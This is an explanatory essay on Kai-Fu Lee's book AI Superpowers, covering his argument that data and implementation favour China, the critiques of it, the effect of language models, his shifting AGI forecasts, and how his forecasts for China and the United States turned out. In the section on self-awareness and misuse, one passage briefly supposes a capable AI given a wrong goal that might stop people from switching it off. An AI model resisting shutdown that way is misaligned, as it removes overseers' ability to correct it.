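# Kai-Fu Lee's AI Superpowers: China, data and the age of implementation

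## What AI Superpowers argues and why Lee expected China to catch up

*AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order* is a book by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published it in September 2018. Lee argues that artificial intelligence (AI) had moved from a period of research breakthroughs to one of practical application, and that this change suited China better than the United States. In the later chapters he discusses the jobs he expected AI to take. The book reached number six on the New York Times best-seller list, and according to a 2025 profile in The Wire China, US senators were reading it before publication.

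In the opening chapter of *AI Superpowers*, Lee writes that applying AI skilfully is China's best opportunity to catch up with the United States and "possibly surpass" it. Reviewers sometimes stated this thesis more boldly. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, summed it up as China overtaking the United States within a decade.

### The author and his interests

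Lee was born in Taipei, moved to the United States in 1973 and received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His thesis described what the scholar Gabriele de Seta calls the first system to recognise continuous speech from any speaker. He worked as a researcher at Apple, moved to Beijing in 1998 to found and direct the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, and ran Google's business in China from 2005. High (2018), in *Thoughts On The AI Superpowers From The Person Who Understands Them Best*, notes that Google's market share in China rose from 9 to 24 per cent by 2009. Lee left that September, a few months before Google gave up its Chinese search service, and started the venture capital firm now called Sinovation Ventures.

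So Lee had invested in the industry whose rise he was predicting. High put Sinovation at $2 billion when the book came out, with a third of it in AI. The Wire China lists the face-recognition company Megvii and the self-driving company WeRide among Sinovation's holdings. It also lists Chinese government bodies among the firm's backers, including the Xiamen Municipal Finance Bureau, which put in roughly $68 million. Lee was open about much of this. He began a 2018 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, by saying that his firm invested essentially only in China and in AI more than anything else. Several of his examples that day, from an app that approves loans in two seconds to a $300,000 robot dishwasher, came from companies he had funded. His investments don't make the argument wrong, but they gave him a financial interest in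 much of the evidence he used to support it.

### Deep learning and China's "Sputnik moment"

Lee's argument depends on deep learning, a way of training software on examples instead of writing rules for it. A deep-learning network has many layers of simple units, connected by adjustable numbers called parameters, and can have billions of them. Engineers feed in labelled examples, such as past loans marked with whether the borrower defaulted, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network can then estimate whether a new borrower will default. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that older networks had only a layer or two, so people had to decide in advance which facts about a borrower mattered. With many layers, they can include all the data they have. One of his examples is the battery level of the applicant's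 phone, which turned out to correlate slightly with repayment.

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee writes that deep learning needs a great deal of relevant data, a strong algorithm, a narrow domain and a concrete goal, and that it fails if any one of these is missing. A network that approves loans, for example, cannot manage investments. The public turning point came in 2012 at ImageNet, an image-recognition competition. According to Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough*, a Toronto team under Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on the huge collection of pictures that Fei-Fei Li had assembled, and became the first to pass 75 per cent accuracy. From the following year, every winning team used deep learning.

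In Lee's account, the board game Go brought AI to China's attention. Go is more than 2,500 years old and has more possible positions than the universe has atoms. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a deep-learning program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Kai-Fu Lee writes that more than 280 million people in China watched, while most Americans barely noticed. In May 2017 AlphaGo defeated the world's best player, the nineteen-year-old Ke Jie, who is Chinese. Lee calls these victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into founding NASA and paying for science education.

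On July 20, 2017, less than two months after Ke's defeat, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national plan for AI. It had completed the text by July 8, so the 2016 match more likely prompted the plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets for the core AI industry in those years were 150 billion, 400 billion and 1 trillion yuan. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough leading researchers. By Lee's figures, Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing the United States for the first time.

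### Two transitions

Lee expected China to catch up in AI despite its shortage of original theory and leading researchers, because he thought both mattered less by 2018 than they used to.

Lee's argument starts from the claim that breakthroughs in AI are rare. In his talks that autumn, he said the field had produced only one in about sixty years, deep learning, and that the headlines about Go, chess and cancer diagnosis described applications of it. His favourite comparison is with electricity. Once people understood it, others did the long work of using it to light rooms, cook food and power trains.

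The discovery was also public, because AI researchers publish quickly and openly. Lee told IEEE Spectrum, in *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, that many practitioners already knew the algorithms well. Other countries could therefore start from the same place as the country that made the discovery. Speed, execution, capital and above all data set competitors apart, because a deep-learning system improves with more training examples. Lee had drawn this conclusion before the book appeared, in a paper with Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group. They wrote, as Axios reported in *New paper*, that a very good scientist with a lot of data will beat a brilliant one with little.

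AI Superpowers argues that AI was going through two transitions. The first was from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, which shifted the advantage from original research laboratories to entrepreneurs who could find a use for a known method and make it work. The second was from an age of expertise to an age of data, in which a large supply of examples could make up for a shortage of elite scientists. Both transitions favored China because they reduced the importance of what it was short of and rewarded what it had plenty of.

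At the Council on Foreign Relations, Lee said his premise was that there would be no second breakthrough like deep learning, and that this "may very well be wrong". He thought one was possible within ten years but said he did not know how likely it was. If it came, he expected the United States to lead it.

### Who leads on the four inputs

Lee argues that an AI superpower needs four things: abundant data, tenacious entrepreneurs, well-trained AI scientists and a supportive policy environment. According to *China will lead the AI revolution*, a set of reader's notes, he puts China ahead on data, entrepreneurs and policy, and the United States ahead on scientists. This fits Lee's own remarks, though SuperSummary's study guide, *AI Superpowers*, describes China as ahead on all four.

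Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that whether the United States or China had more AI scientists depended on their level of skill. He guessed that there were perhaps a thousand "super experts", with ten in the United States for every one in China. China would have somewhat more of the hundred thousand or so regular experts, and many more of the million engineers with more modest skills. He concluded that China had the people to build AI products but not to "disrupt AI".

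Lee argued that China's advantage in data came from the amount collected on each user as well as the number of users. China had more than 800 million internet users, but Lee conceded to IEEE Spectrum that Google, with its worldwide audience, probably had more users than Tencent, the owner of the messaging and payment app WeChat. He still thought Tencent's data was better, because it came from people with one language and similar habits, while Google's data from Estonia might be no help in India. Tencent's data also covered far more of each person's life, since the average Chinese user spent half of their online time inside WeChat, paying bills, hailing cars and ordering dinner. Lee and Triolo estimated that people in China paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans did, used phones for food delivery 10 times as much and rode shared bicycles 300 times as much. At the Council on Foreign Relations,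 Lee offered a rule of thumb that three to four times the users, multiplied by three to four times the data on each, gives a Chinese company roughly ten times the data of an American equivalent. The book therefore describes China as the Saudi Arabia of data, a description that has been much disputed.

### Gladiators

Somebody still has to find profitable uses for known methods, and Lee thought Chinese founders were better at this than American ones. He gives some cultural reasons, including an acceptance of copying and recent memories of poverty, but his stronger argument is about selection.

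In the Chinese market Lee describes, copying carries no stigma, so rivals soon offer the same product and a good idea no longer protects the company that had it. Lower prices and faster improvements help for a while, but the best protection is hard operational work, such as running warehouses or a fleet of couriers, because a competitor cannot reproduce that by studying an app. Lee calls this "going heavy". Companies that cannot do these things fail, and their founders often try again with what they have learned. In *Kai-Fu Lee Says U.S. Tech Companies Aren't Ready for Chinese AI*, Lee described the result to Bloomberg Businessweek as a pyramid in which most copycats never get off the base but the few who climb are formidable. He calls them gladiators. In Silicon Valley, rivals tend to leave the first company in a market alone because copying carries a stigma, and that company can grow complacent.

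His main example is Wang Xing, who had already copied Facebook and Twitter when he founded Meituan as an imitation of Groupon, the American site that sells discount vouchers for restaurants and shops. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Groupon Effect in China* reports that China had more than 1,800 group-buying sites at the end of 2010 and 4,800 by the middle of 2011. Their average gross margins fell from 15–18 per cent in December 2010 to about 5 per cent within months, while Groupon's margins in the United States were 40–45 per cent. Five of the big sites still announced plans to spend up to $200 million on marketing in 2011. Wang predicted that nine in ten sites would close by the end of that year. Lee expected about ten sites to survive.

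Wang got through it partly by spending less than the others. According to a Chinese profile by He Jiayan, which Schneider paraphrases in *Meituan's CEO Wang Xing at 40, Without Doubts*, Wang saved his cash and let his rivals' advertising teach the public what a voucher was. He offered only one deal a day, so that each merchant felt the benefit, and was the first to refund customers automatically when a voucher expired. Then he raised a large round of investment and boasted about it online, which frightened competitors and reassured buyers. Lee tells the story through an old Chinese maxim about building high walls and storing grain, with the walls standing for Wang's superior product and the grain for his venture funding.

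Meituan went into food delivery in 2013 and merged with the review site Dianping in 2015. Lee told Bloomberg Businessweek that Wang was willing to hire and manage tens of thousands of couriers, a messy job that American companies preferred to leave to someone else, and that his software kept the cost of a delivery well under a dollar. Oster and Zhang reported in *A Chinese Startup's Big Ambition* that the company was valued at $30 billion eight years after starting as a Groupon clone. He Jiayan was less impressed than Lee, and wondered how a company that had out-executed others without much innovation would cope with dramatic technological change. On Lee's premises the worry is misplaced, because an age of implementation rewards execution. Deliveries also leave a record of who ate what, where and when, so the delivery work that kept competitors out supplied data for training AI.

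### How state support works

In Lee's account, Beijing names a priority and sets targets, and ambitious local officials compete to meet them. They try different policies, and other places copy what works. Central spending plays a smaller role in this account than one might expect.

He had watched this happen with a campaign for "mass entrepreneurship and innovation" that began in 2014. Cities opened incubators, offered rent rebates and set up guiding funds, through which a local government invests public money in a private venture fund and gives up some of its profit to the fund's managers, making it easier to attract private capital. Lee thought the guiding funds were quite successful but most of the start-up accelerators were not. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the campaign had a bigger effect on attitudes. When he began investing, he had to take recruits' parents and fiancées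 to dinner to persuade them that a start-up was a respectable place to work, but five years of official encouragement had made this unnecessary.

Lee saw the same pattern in China's 2017 AI plan. As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to it, yet banks that read it became more willing to buy AI software, and the companies in his own portfolio sold a lot more. Cities also provided what private firms could not build or afford. Lee told the McKinsey Global Institute that some cities subsidized AI companies that moved there, and elsewhere he described a new highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with self-driving cars.

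Lee accepts that this way of governing wastes money, and some of the incubators stood empty. But he argues that overspending in the short run greatly sped up China's shift from manufacturing towards innovation. He adds that American politicians seldom take such risks, because voters overlook the successes and opponents turn each failure into an attack advertisement.

Lee calls the underlying attitude "techno-utilitarian". Officials let companies try an unproven technology on a limited scale and then push into legal grey areas if it works. They accept losses for particular people or industries in return for a wider gain. This is how they let Alibaba and Tencent into payments, and by Lee's account they left no room for credit card companies. He used self-driving lorries to show the contrast with America. The US truckers' union was asking President Trump to forbid tests on highways, while China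 was building roads to suit the vehicles, and Chinese firms would collect the data from those roads. Lee said a strong government might have an advantage if AI set off a crisis, but that he was not advocating any form of government.

### The four waves

The inputs matter more for some applications of AI than for others, and Lee divides the applications into four overlapping waves according to what they do and the data they use. His slides, *The Era of AI* (2020), list the years 1998, 2004, 2011 and 2015 alongside the waves. His most compact definitions are in *The Four Waves of A.I* (2018), an essay adapted from the book.

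Internet AI learns from what people do online. Each click or purchase records a preference, so users label the data without meaning to. A site can train a system on those records to choose the articles or advertisements that will keep a visitor longest or earn the most money. This takes a large number of active users, which companies in both China and the United States had.

Business AI uses records that organisations already keep. A bank, for instance, can train a neural network on thousands of old loans to find signs of default that its loan officers missed. Lee thought American companies were well ahead in business AI because they had stored their records in orderly form for years, while many Chinese firms had little business software.

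Perception AI depends on data that nobody had collected before, from cameras, microphones and other sensors in the physical world. In a shop without cashiers, cameras register what a customer puts in a pocket and the system charges for it. Lee thought China had the advantage in this wave because manufacturers in Shenzhen could make hardware cheaply and quickly, and because China was more willing to collect data in public places.

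Autonomous AI combines the other three waves and adds movement. A self-driving car, for example, uses images and sensor readings to recognize a stop sign, then brakes. Lee considered this the most important and most difficult wave, and the one where elite researchers still mattered most. He expected the United States to stay ahead if the main obstacle turned out to be technology, and China to lead if it turned out to be policy. Lee also scored each country in every wave for 2018 and forecast its scores for 2023.

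## Was the age of discovery over, and does data decide who leads?

Lee's case for China depends on two claims, that discoveries on the scale of deep learning had stopped, at least for some years, and that data would then matter more than anything else. If new discoveries kept coming, America's advantage in elite scientists would remain valuable. If data mattered less than Lee thought, China would lose much of the benefit of having so much of it.

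### The Saudi Arabia of data

Gao and Wu (2018), in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, reported the comparison Lee made at the China Development Forum that September. Lee's better argument for it is about how much a company knows about each person, rather than the size of China's population. A company that sees a customer's lunches, taxis and doctor's appointments as well as her searches has to guess less about the rest of her life than one that sees only her searches.

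This is why Lee kept citing his ratios for mobile payments, food delivery and shared bicycles, which ranged from 10 to 1 up to 300 to 1. In CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*, he said companies could feed these records into an engine that made money and improved the service. He also said Chinese users looked less closely at privacy than Americans did.

The ratios are weaker evidence than they look because they count how often people do something by phone, and an American who pays by card leaves a record too. Lee partly conceded this when he told CBS News that the US government could look at Visa and Mastercard transactions for tax purposes. He also said the traffic through China's telecom companies was too large and too raw to be useful for AI. He meant this as reassurance about surveillance, but it also implies that a large volume of data is not very useful by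 itself.

### Five ways to measure data

In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), the analyst Matt Sheehan compared data to labour, where workers' skills and mobility matter as much as their number. He split data into five dimensions and judged China and the United States on each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Who leads | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Mixed | Chinese companies grow faster at home, but American ones reach the world. WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion. |
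| Depth | How much of each user's behaviour a company records | China | City dwellers run far more of their offline lives through their phones. |
| Quality | Accuracy and orderly digital storage | United States | American records are more reliable, and hospitals, companies and public offices digitised them earlier. |
| Diversity | Variety of people in the data | United States | The American population is more mixed, and its companies have users everywhere. |
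| Access | Use of data from public spaces | China | Cities and police forces share camera data with private firms. |

Lee stressed the depth of China's data, and Sheehan agreed with him about it, but a weakness in another dimension can spoil that advantage. If officials have recorded past air pollution inaccurately, a system trained on their figures will give bad smog warnings however many figures there are. A network trained on a billion Chinese faces may be less accurate in Ethiopia or Norway. Sheehan did think one kind of diversity favoured China, because its users range from rich Shanghai residents to poor farmers in Guizhou, which could help Chinese companies sell to Indonesia or India. He also thought people overrated China's access to public data, because many of its cameras had no AI and many of the rest could not feed their footage into larger systems. He called his judgements relatively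 subjective and did not add them up to name a winner.

Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objected to comparing data with oil. Oil can run almost any engine, but data on takeaway orders can't be used to train a car to recognise cyclists. The analysts argued that a country's total data is therefore a poor measure of its advantage. A country gains an advantage in a particular application by being the first to have the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. They were writing about military AI, where they expected China's commercial data to be of little use, while Lee was writing mainly about business. Their point still applies to his argument, because he also says that a deep-learning network works only in a narrow domain. If so, China had separate leads in the activities it recorded best, rather than a lead in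 AI as a whole.

In 2020 the Oxford scholars Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne went further, arguing that China looked less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had looked to dominate computers in the 1980s. In their view, the important factor was how efficiently a system learned from its data. AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself before it beat Lee Sedol, far more than any person needs. By changing a few pixels, researchers had also made an algorithm mistake dogs and school buses for ostriches, which showed how shallow such learning could be. Frey and Osborne even thought that plentiful data might harm China by encouraging its companies to keep using wasteful methods, much as cheap oil had helped petrol cars displace electric ones.

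Frey and Osborne also argued that state-led imitation had helped the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea to catch up, but that none of them had overtaken the United States. They thought censorship would make it even harder for China to move from imitation to invention, and noted that none of the 100 most cited patents since 2003 was Chinese. The patent count is weak evidence, because citations take years to build up and the list favours countries that were already strong at the start. They were right that the next great advance would come from the United States, but it came from systems that used more data than any before them, an approach they had expected to run into diminishing returns.

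### Evidence from face recognition

The best evidence on Lee's side comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, in which the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether government data helps Chinese companies make commercial products. Public security agencies hire face-recognition firms to analyse video from street cameras, and the firms can train their systems on the footage. One 2018 contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

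Beraja and colleagues compared 919 firms with one another, all of which got their first government contract from a public security agency. Comparing them with firms that had no such contract would have been misleading, because the police may pick better firms and a contract also brings money and connections. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the surrounding prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. They used official software registrations to count each firm's products before and after the contract.

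Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 per cent on the level before the contract. For government software the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts. The effect on commercial software held when the economists allowed for each firm's age, funding and earlier output, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai or kept only firms working outside their home province. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, David Yang explained that the police and a shop that wants to tell new customers from returning ones need algorithms that do much the same thing.

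This is good evidence that data can give companies an advantage, but it supports a narrower claim than Lee's. Beraja and colleagues could not see what data the agencies gave firms, so they used cameras as a stand-in. They counted releases, which are a rough guide to quality, and the program that sorted products by type of customer had a median accuracy of 72 per cent. Every firm was Chinese, so the study can't show how much of China's lead over American firms came from data. The data also came from the state, whereas Lee's case rests mainly on what private apps collect. Face recognition is close to an ideal case, because the police and shops want similar results from similar pictures, and nothing in the study suggests that street video would help a firm build a chatbot or find a drug.

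### What language models learn from

All these arguments are about systems that learn a task from examples of that task. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, instead start by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text and computer code, much of it from the public internet. Nobody has to label this data, because the text already contains the next word. Lee told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that the network has too few parameters to memorise everything it is trained on, so it has to find patterns.

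Records of what people order for lunch are almost no help in training a language model. Chinese and American companies can both gather public web pages, so the differences between them come more from how much compute they can afford and how well their researchers use it. Private data still matters at the next stage, but it consists of judgments from people hired to decide which of two answers is better. Lee said his own language-model company, 01.AI, looked for labellers who would do well on something like the SAT, the American college entrance test.

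More recently, companies have trained models to reason at length before they answer. A common method is to give the model mathematics or programming problems that a computer can mark, and to reinforce whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. The model then produces much of its own training material by practising. In 2019, Sheehan pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, and warned that if such methods spread, user data would become less valuable, and advanced chips and research talent more valuable.

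Lee had seen the danger too. He told an Asia House conference in Singapore that learning to train AI with less data would be a huge breakthrough but would also "neutralise China's advantage". Language models did this indirectly. They need far more data in total than earlier systems but much less for each new task, because a user can often get one to do something unfamiliar with an instruction and a few examples.

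In 2024 Lee still called data the new oil, because more text made a better model. That was true, but the data he meant was now text rather than payment and delivery records. By that December he was also saying, in Sun (2024), *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*, that the supply of text was growing too slowly and that extra chips were bringing smaller gains, because large groups of chips spend so much time passing data to one another. He said that going from one chip to two might give the work of 1.95, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 might add very little. Reasoning offered a second way to use compute, while the model was answering.

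Lee's argument holds up better outside language models. Records of users' behaviour still help apps choose the next video or advertisement. Robots need data about the physical world, and Lee pointed out in 2024 that they have no equivalent of thousands of years of writing to learn from. DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* describes how China has continued to treat data as an economic resource, creating official markets for it and letting companies count it as an asset on their balance sheets.

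### Discovery or engineering?

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China a story that he called apocryphal. In it, a senior Chinese official phones Lee to ask why the Americans came up with ChatGPT if China was going to be the AI superpower.

Whether the age of discovery was over depends partly on whether ChatGPT counts as a new discovery. Three advances led to the models of 2026. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that lets a model relate each word in a passage to the others. Researchers then found that increasing the model's size, data and compute, which they call scaling, improved performance fairly predictably. The third advance, training models to reason, came later.

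These can look like proof that discovery had not ended, and Lee's reaction supports that view. He told The Economic Club of New York that he had thought AGI needed "five or six more huge breakthroughs", and that reaching it by predicting the next word had seemed inconceivable. He estimated that OpenAI's success surprised 99 per cent of the AI community. A result that surprises nearly every expert is hard to call the routine use of a known method. In Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he listed ChatGPT as a breakthrough alongside the iPhone and the reusable rocket.

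Large language models can also look like engineering on published ideas. The transformer was published a year before Lee's book, and it is a deep-learning network, trained in the same basic way as the ones he described. OpenAI committed more to it than others had dared to and made it work on a huge scale. Rivals then followed quickly, which is how Lee had said known methods would spread. By his account, GPT-4 was the only model strong enough for most applications in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 several companies, including his own, had capable models at a fraction of the price.

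The surprise seems to be the stronger evidence, at least for scaling, since nobody in 2018 could have looked up what a much larger model would be able to do. But Lee's argument has a problem either way. If these advances were discoveries, they came mainly from American laboratories, as he had said another breakthrough would. If they were engineering, the engineers competed on chips, money and research skill much more than on consumer data. China could still do well in such a contest, but not because of its consumer data, the advantage Lee had stressed most.

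In 2024 Lee left open whether the age of discovery was over. He said China would surely catch up if AI had entered a phase of execution, but the United States would keep its lead if more innovations were coming, and for longer if companies kept them to themselves. This last condition matters because the book's argument relies on researchers publishing openly, and by then Lee was complaining that OpenAI should call itself Closed AI.

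### Lee's doubts about artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Lee's doubts about it follow from his view of discovery. If the field had produced one real breakthrough in sixty years and AGI needed several more, AGI had to be a long way off. In *AI Superpowers*, he writes that there were no known algorithms for AGI, that it was "many decades, if not centuries, away", and that it might never come. This was an ordinary view at the time. In 2021, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, written by an expert panel as part of a long-running Stanford study, still classed all the leading applications as narrow AI.

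Lee made the same case in *The Art of AI*, a Project Syndicate interview from around the start of 2020. He said AI still needed to learn in many domains, learn independently of any domain, understand natural language, reason with common sense, plan, and learn from a few examples. He thought this would take a string of advances at least as large as deep learning.

By late 2026 AI had most of these abilities. A single model can write software, translate a contract and work through a physics problem, and it understands ordinary language by any practical test. AI agents plan well enough to finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models can learn new tasks from a few examples, although only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Learning independently of any domain is harder to judge, because when a model does well in a seemingly new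 field, its training data may have covered that field.

Common sense is more uneven. Models that handle hard problems well can still slip on questions that most people find easy.

In 2018 Lee told IEEE Spectrum that people could conceptualise, strategise and create, while AI was only a very good pattern recogniser. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A pattern recogniser in Lee's sense seems unlikely to have contributed much to that proof.

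Lee separately listed what emotionally intelligent robots might need, including self-awareness, humour, love, empathy and an appreciation of beauty. Language models can write jokes and comforting replies, but we can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they feel anything.

Lee changed his forecast quickly once language models arrived. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (2021), he still described AI's strength as "single-domain tasks". Two years later he told TIME that AGI had already been achieved by some measures and was within grasp by others. At the end of 2024 he endorsed an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that AGI would arrive around 2030, which assumed it would take another improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. According to Kabar's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025), Lee now prefers to define AGI as AI that is better than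 90 per cent of people at 90 per cent of tasks, and he expected it in about five years. That is an easier standard than matching everything people can do, which explains some of the change, but he had once allowed for centuries, so most of the change is in the forecast itself.

In August 2026 Lee said that nobody could compete with AI in a field rich in data, but that AI had no "right brain", meaning intuitive and creative thinking, and could never have produced ChatGPT or the iPhone by itself. His examples are new products, so a mathematical proof by AI doesn't directly refute him, but it does make his general claim that AI lacks creativity harder to defend.

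### Self-awareness, misuse and haste

Lee told Project Syndicate that fear of AGI was overhyped and that self-driving cars were not going to "wake up" and band together into a superintelligence. More recently, he told the TED AI conference that, in the short term, he was less afraid of AI becoming self-aware than of what people would do with it, according to VentureBeat.

However, self-awareness is a poor test of danger, which depends on what a system can do and what its goal is. A chess program beats its opponent without any inner life that we know of. A much more capable system could do great harm in the same way if its makers gave it the wrong goal and enough access to act on it. It might even stop people from switching it off, because it could not reach its goal once they had. Lee's reassurance was reasonable for the narrow systems of 2018, but they were safe in this respect because their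 abilities were limited, and he now expects those limits to disappear.

Lee says he worries about misuse and haste. He told TIME that people might use AI to create weapons or to manipulate others with misinformation. At the TED AI conference he said that racing companies would release products with holes for others to exploit, and that he expected "some terrible event" to be a wake-up call. Kabar quotes him saying that the largest companies were moving too fast and not testing their systems properly. His worry about haste brings him closer to the people whose fears he had played down, since a company in a hurry is also more likely to overlook a badly chosen goal in its AI system.

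Lee wants companies to pay for the harm they cause, as card issuers pay for fraud, so that they have a reason to prevent it. In 2024 he said he would support a six-month pause in AI development if anyone could enforce it and reliably detect violations. He thought this impractical because AI has no equivalent of the nuclear material that inspectors can look for.

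## How the forecasts for China, the United States and other countries turned out

*China will lead the AI revolution* gives Lee's scores for the four waves, which divide the lead between China and the United States. China's share is listed first.

| Wave | 2018 | Forecast for 2023 | Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | 50–50 | 60–40 | Reach and revenue of the largest apps | US ahead on reach in 2023, revenue about level by 2025 |
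| Business AI | 10–90 | 30–70 | Business spending on AI | About 15–85 in 2023, US still far ahead in 2025 |
| Perception AI | 60–40 | 80–20 | Face-recognition exports and accuracy tests | China ahead by about 60–40 in 2023, Japan strong by 2025 |
| Autonomous AI | 10–90 | 50–50 | Robotaxi rides and humanoid robot shipments | China ahead on rides in 2023. In 2025, US ahead on rides and China on robots |

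Lee did not say how to measure his forecasts, so the indicators used here are not his, and other indicators would give somewhat different results. His own judgements also varied. He said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that the United States led in internet AI, but in the book he rated the United States and China as even.

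### Testing the four waves

TikTok is the best evidence for Lee's internet forecast. Its Beijing-based owner, ByteDance, uses AI to choose each user's next video. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021 and had 150 million in the United States by early 2023. But Meta counted 3.19 billion people using at least one of its apps every day at the end of 2023, so Lee's 60–40 forecast overstated China's position. The two companies were closer in revenue, and Reuters reported that ByteDance overtook Meta in the first quarter of 2025, by about $43 billion to $42 billion, though most of ByteDance's money came from China. Politics then limited ByteDance's reach when a US law required a sale. In January 2026, ByteDance handed much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it holds just under 20 per cent.

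In business AI, China made much less progress than Lee forecast. The research firm IDC estimated in 2023 that the United States accounted for more than half of the world's spending on AI systems and China for about a tenth, a split of roughly 15–85 between China and the United States. Revenue in 2025 was even more lopsided. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that Z.ai, a leading Chinese model developer also known as Zhipu, had revenue of $105 million that year. OpenAI took in about $13 billion, although much of that came from consumers. According to VentureBeat, Lee told the TED AI conference in late 2025 that the United States would clearly lead in business adoption because Chinese companies were not in the habit of paying for software subscriptions.

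Lee was right that China would lead the United States in perception AI, but he seems to have overstated the margin. In 2018 Chinese developers took the top five places in a face-recognition test by the US standards agency NIST. Beraja, Yang and other economists later found that Chinese companies had made 201 export deals for the technology and American companies 128, or about 61% and 39% of the two countries' total. By early 2025 Japan's NEC led NIST's ranking for finding one person among 12 million. Lee's score could not reflect that lead because it compared only China and the United States.

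The forecast for autonomous AI was the boldest and has held up best. The Chinese company Baidu provided about 3 million robotaxi rides in 2023, many with a safety worker in the car, compared with about 700,000 by Google's sister company Waymo. In 2025 Waymo provided about 14 million and Baidu about 10 million. China is far ahead in humanoid robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, including more than 5,000 from AgiBot in Shanghai and about 4,200 from Unitree in Hangzhou, while Tesla and the Californian start-up Figure shipped about 150 each. Shipments don't measure how much useful work the robots do. Lee attributes China's lead to its cheap parts, quick suppliers and investors, but he still expects the best research ideas to come from the United States.

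Large language models, the technology that China and the United States ended up competing over most, don't fit neatly into any of Lee's four waves. They don't depend on users' clicks, and companies use them for work that leaves no structured records of past results. Many can also interpret photographs and operate a computer.

### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The Wire China estimated in January 2025 that China's AI sector was a quarter the size of America's. It quoted the business professor Arun Sundararajan, who called the prediction of Chinese leadership "premature".

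Chinese companies were also short of chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced ones. The rules limited both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with the H800, which calculated at nearly full speed but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the US government banned sales of the H800 to China too. Fortune (2024) quoted Lee as saying that 01.AI got as much as it could from the compute it had.

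In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. V3 saved compute by using only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each word or part of a word it processed.

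Lee took this as evidence that the controls were a "double-edged sword" that hurt in the short term but forced Chinese engineers to innovate. He told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears, because it used chips that were legal to buy before the 2023 ban, and because even a very efficient company can do better with more chips. In November 2026, Lee said it was a misconception that Chinese companies built leaner models mainly because of the controls, and argued that the companies were naturally more frugal.

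Chinese companies went on to lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. In his TED AI talk, Lee said that the ten highest-rated were all Chinese and had overtaken Meta's Llama. In March 2025 he had predicted that open models would prevail, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* (2025). But at TED AI he said he did not think they would win, and expected more of the money to stay with closed models. By September 2026 he was comparing OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, and Chinese developers to Google with its cheaper Android phones. In ifeng's *Kai-Fu Lee: Chinese AI Will Win the Battle for Global Coverage* (2026), he said Chinese developers offered models as good as the best from six months earlier at a third of the price, and would reach people in developing countries who could not afford the American products.

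### How large the gap is

*'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind those of the biggest American companies. The estimate was Lee's judgement, not a measurement, and his company sells services built on the Chinese models.

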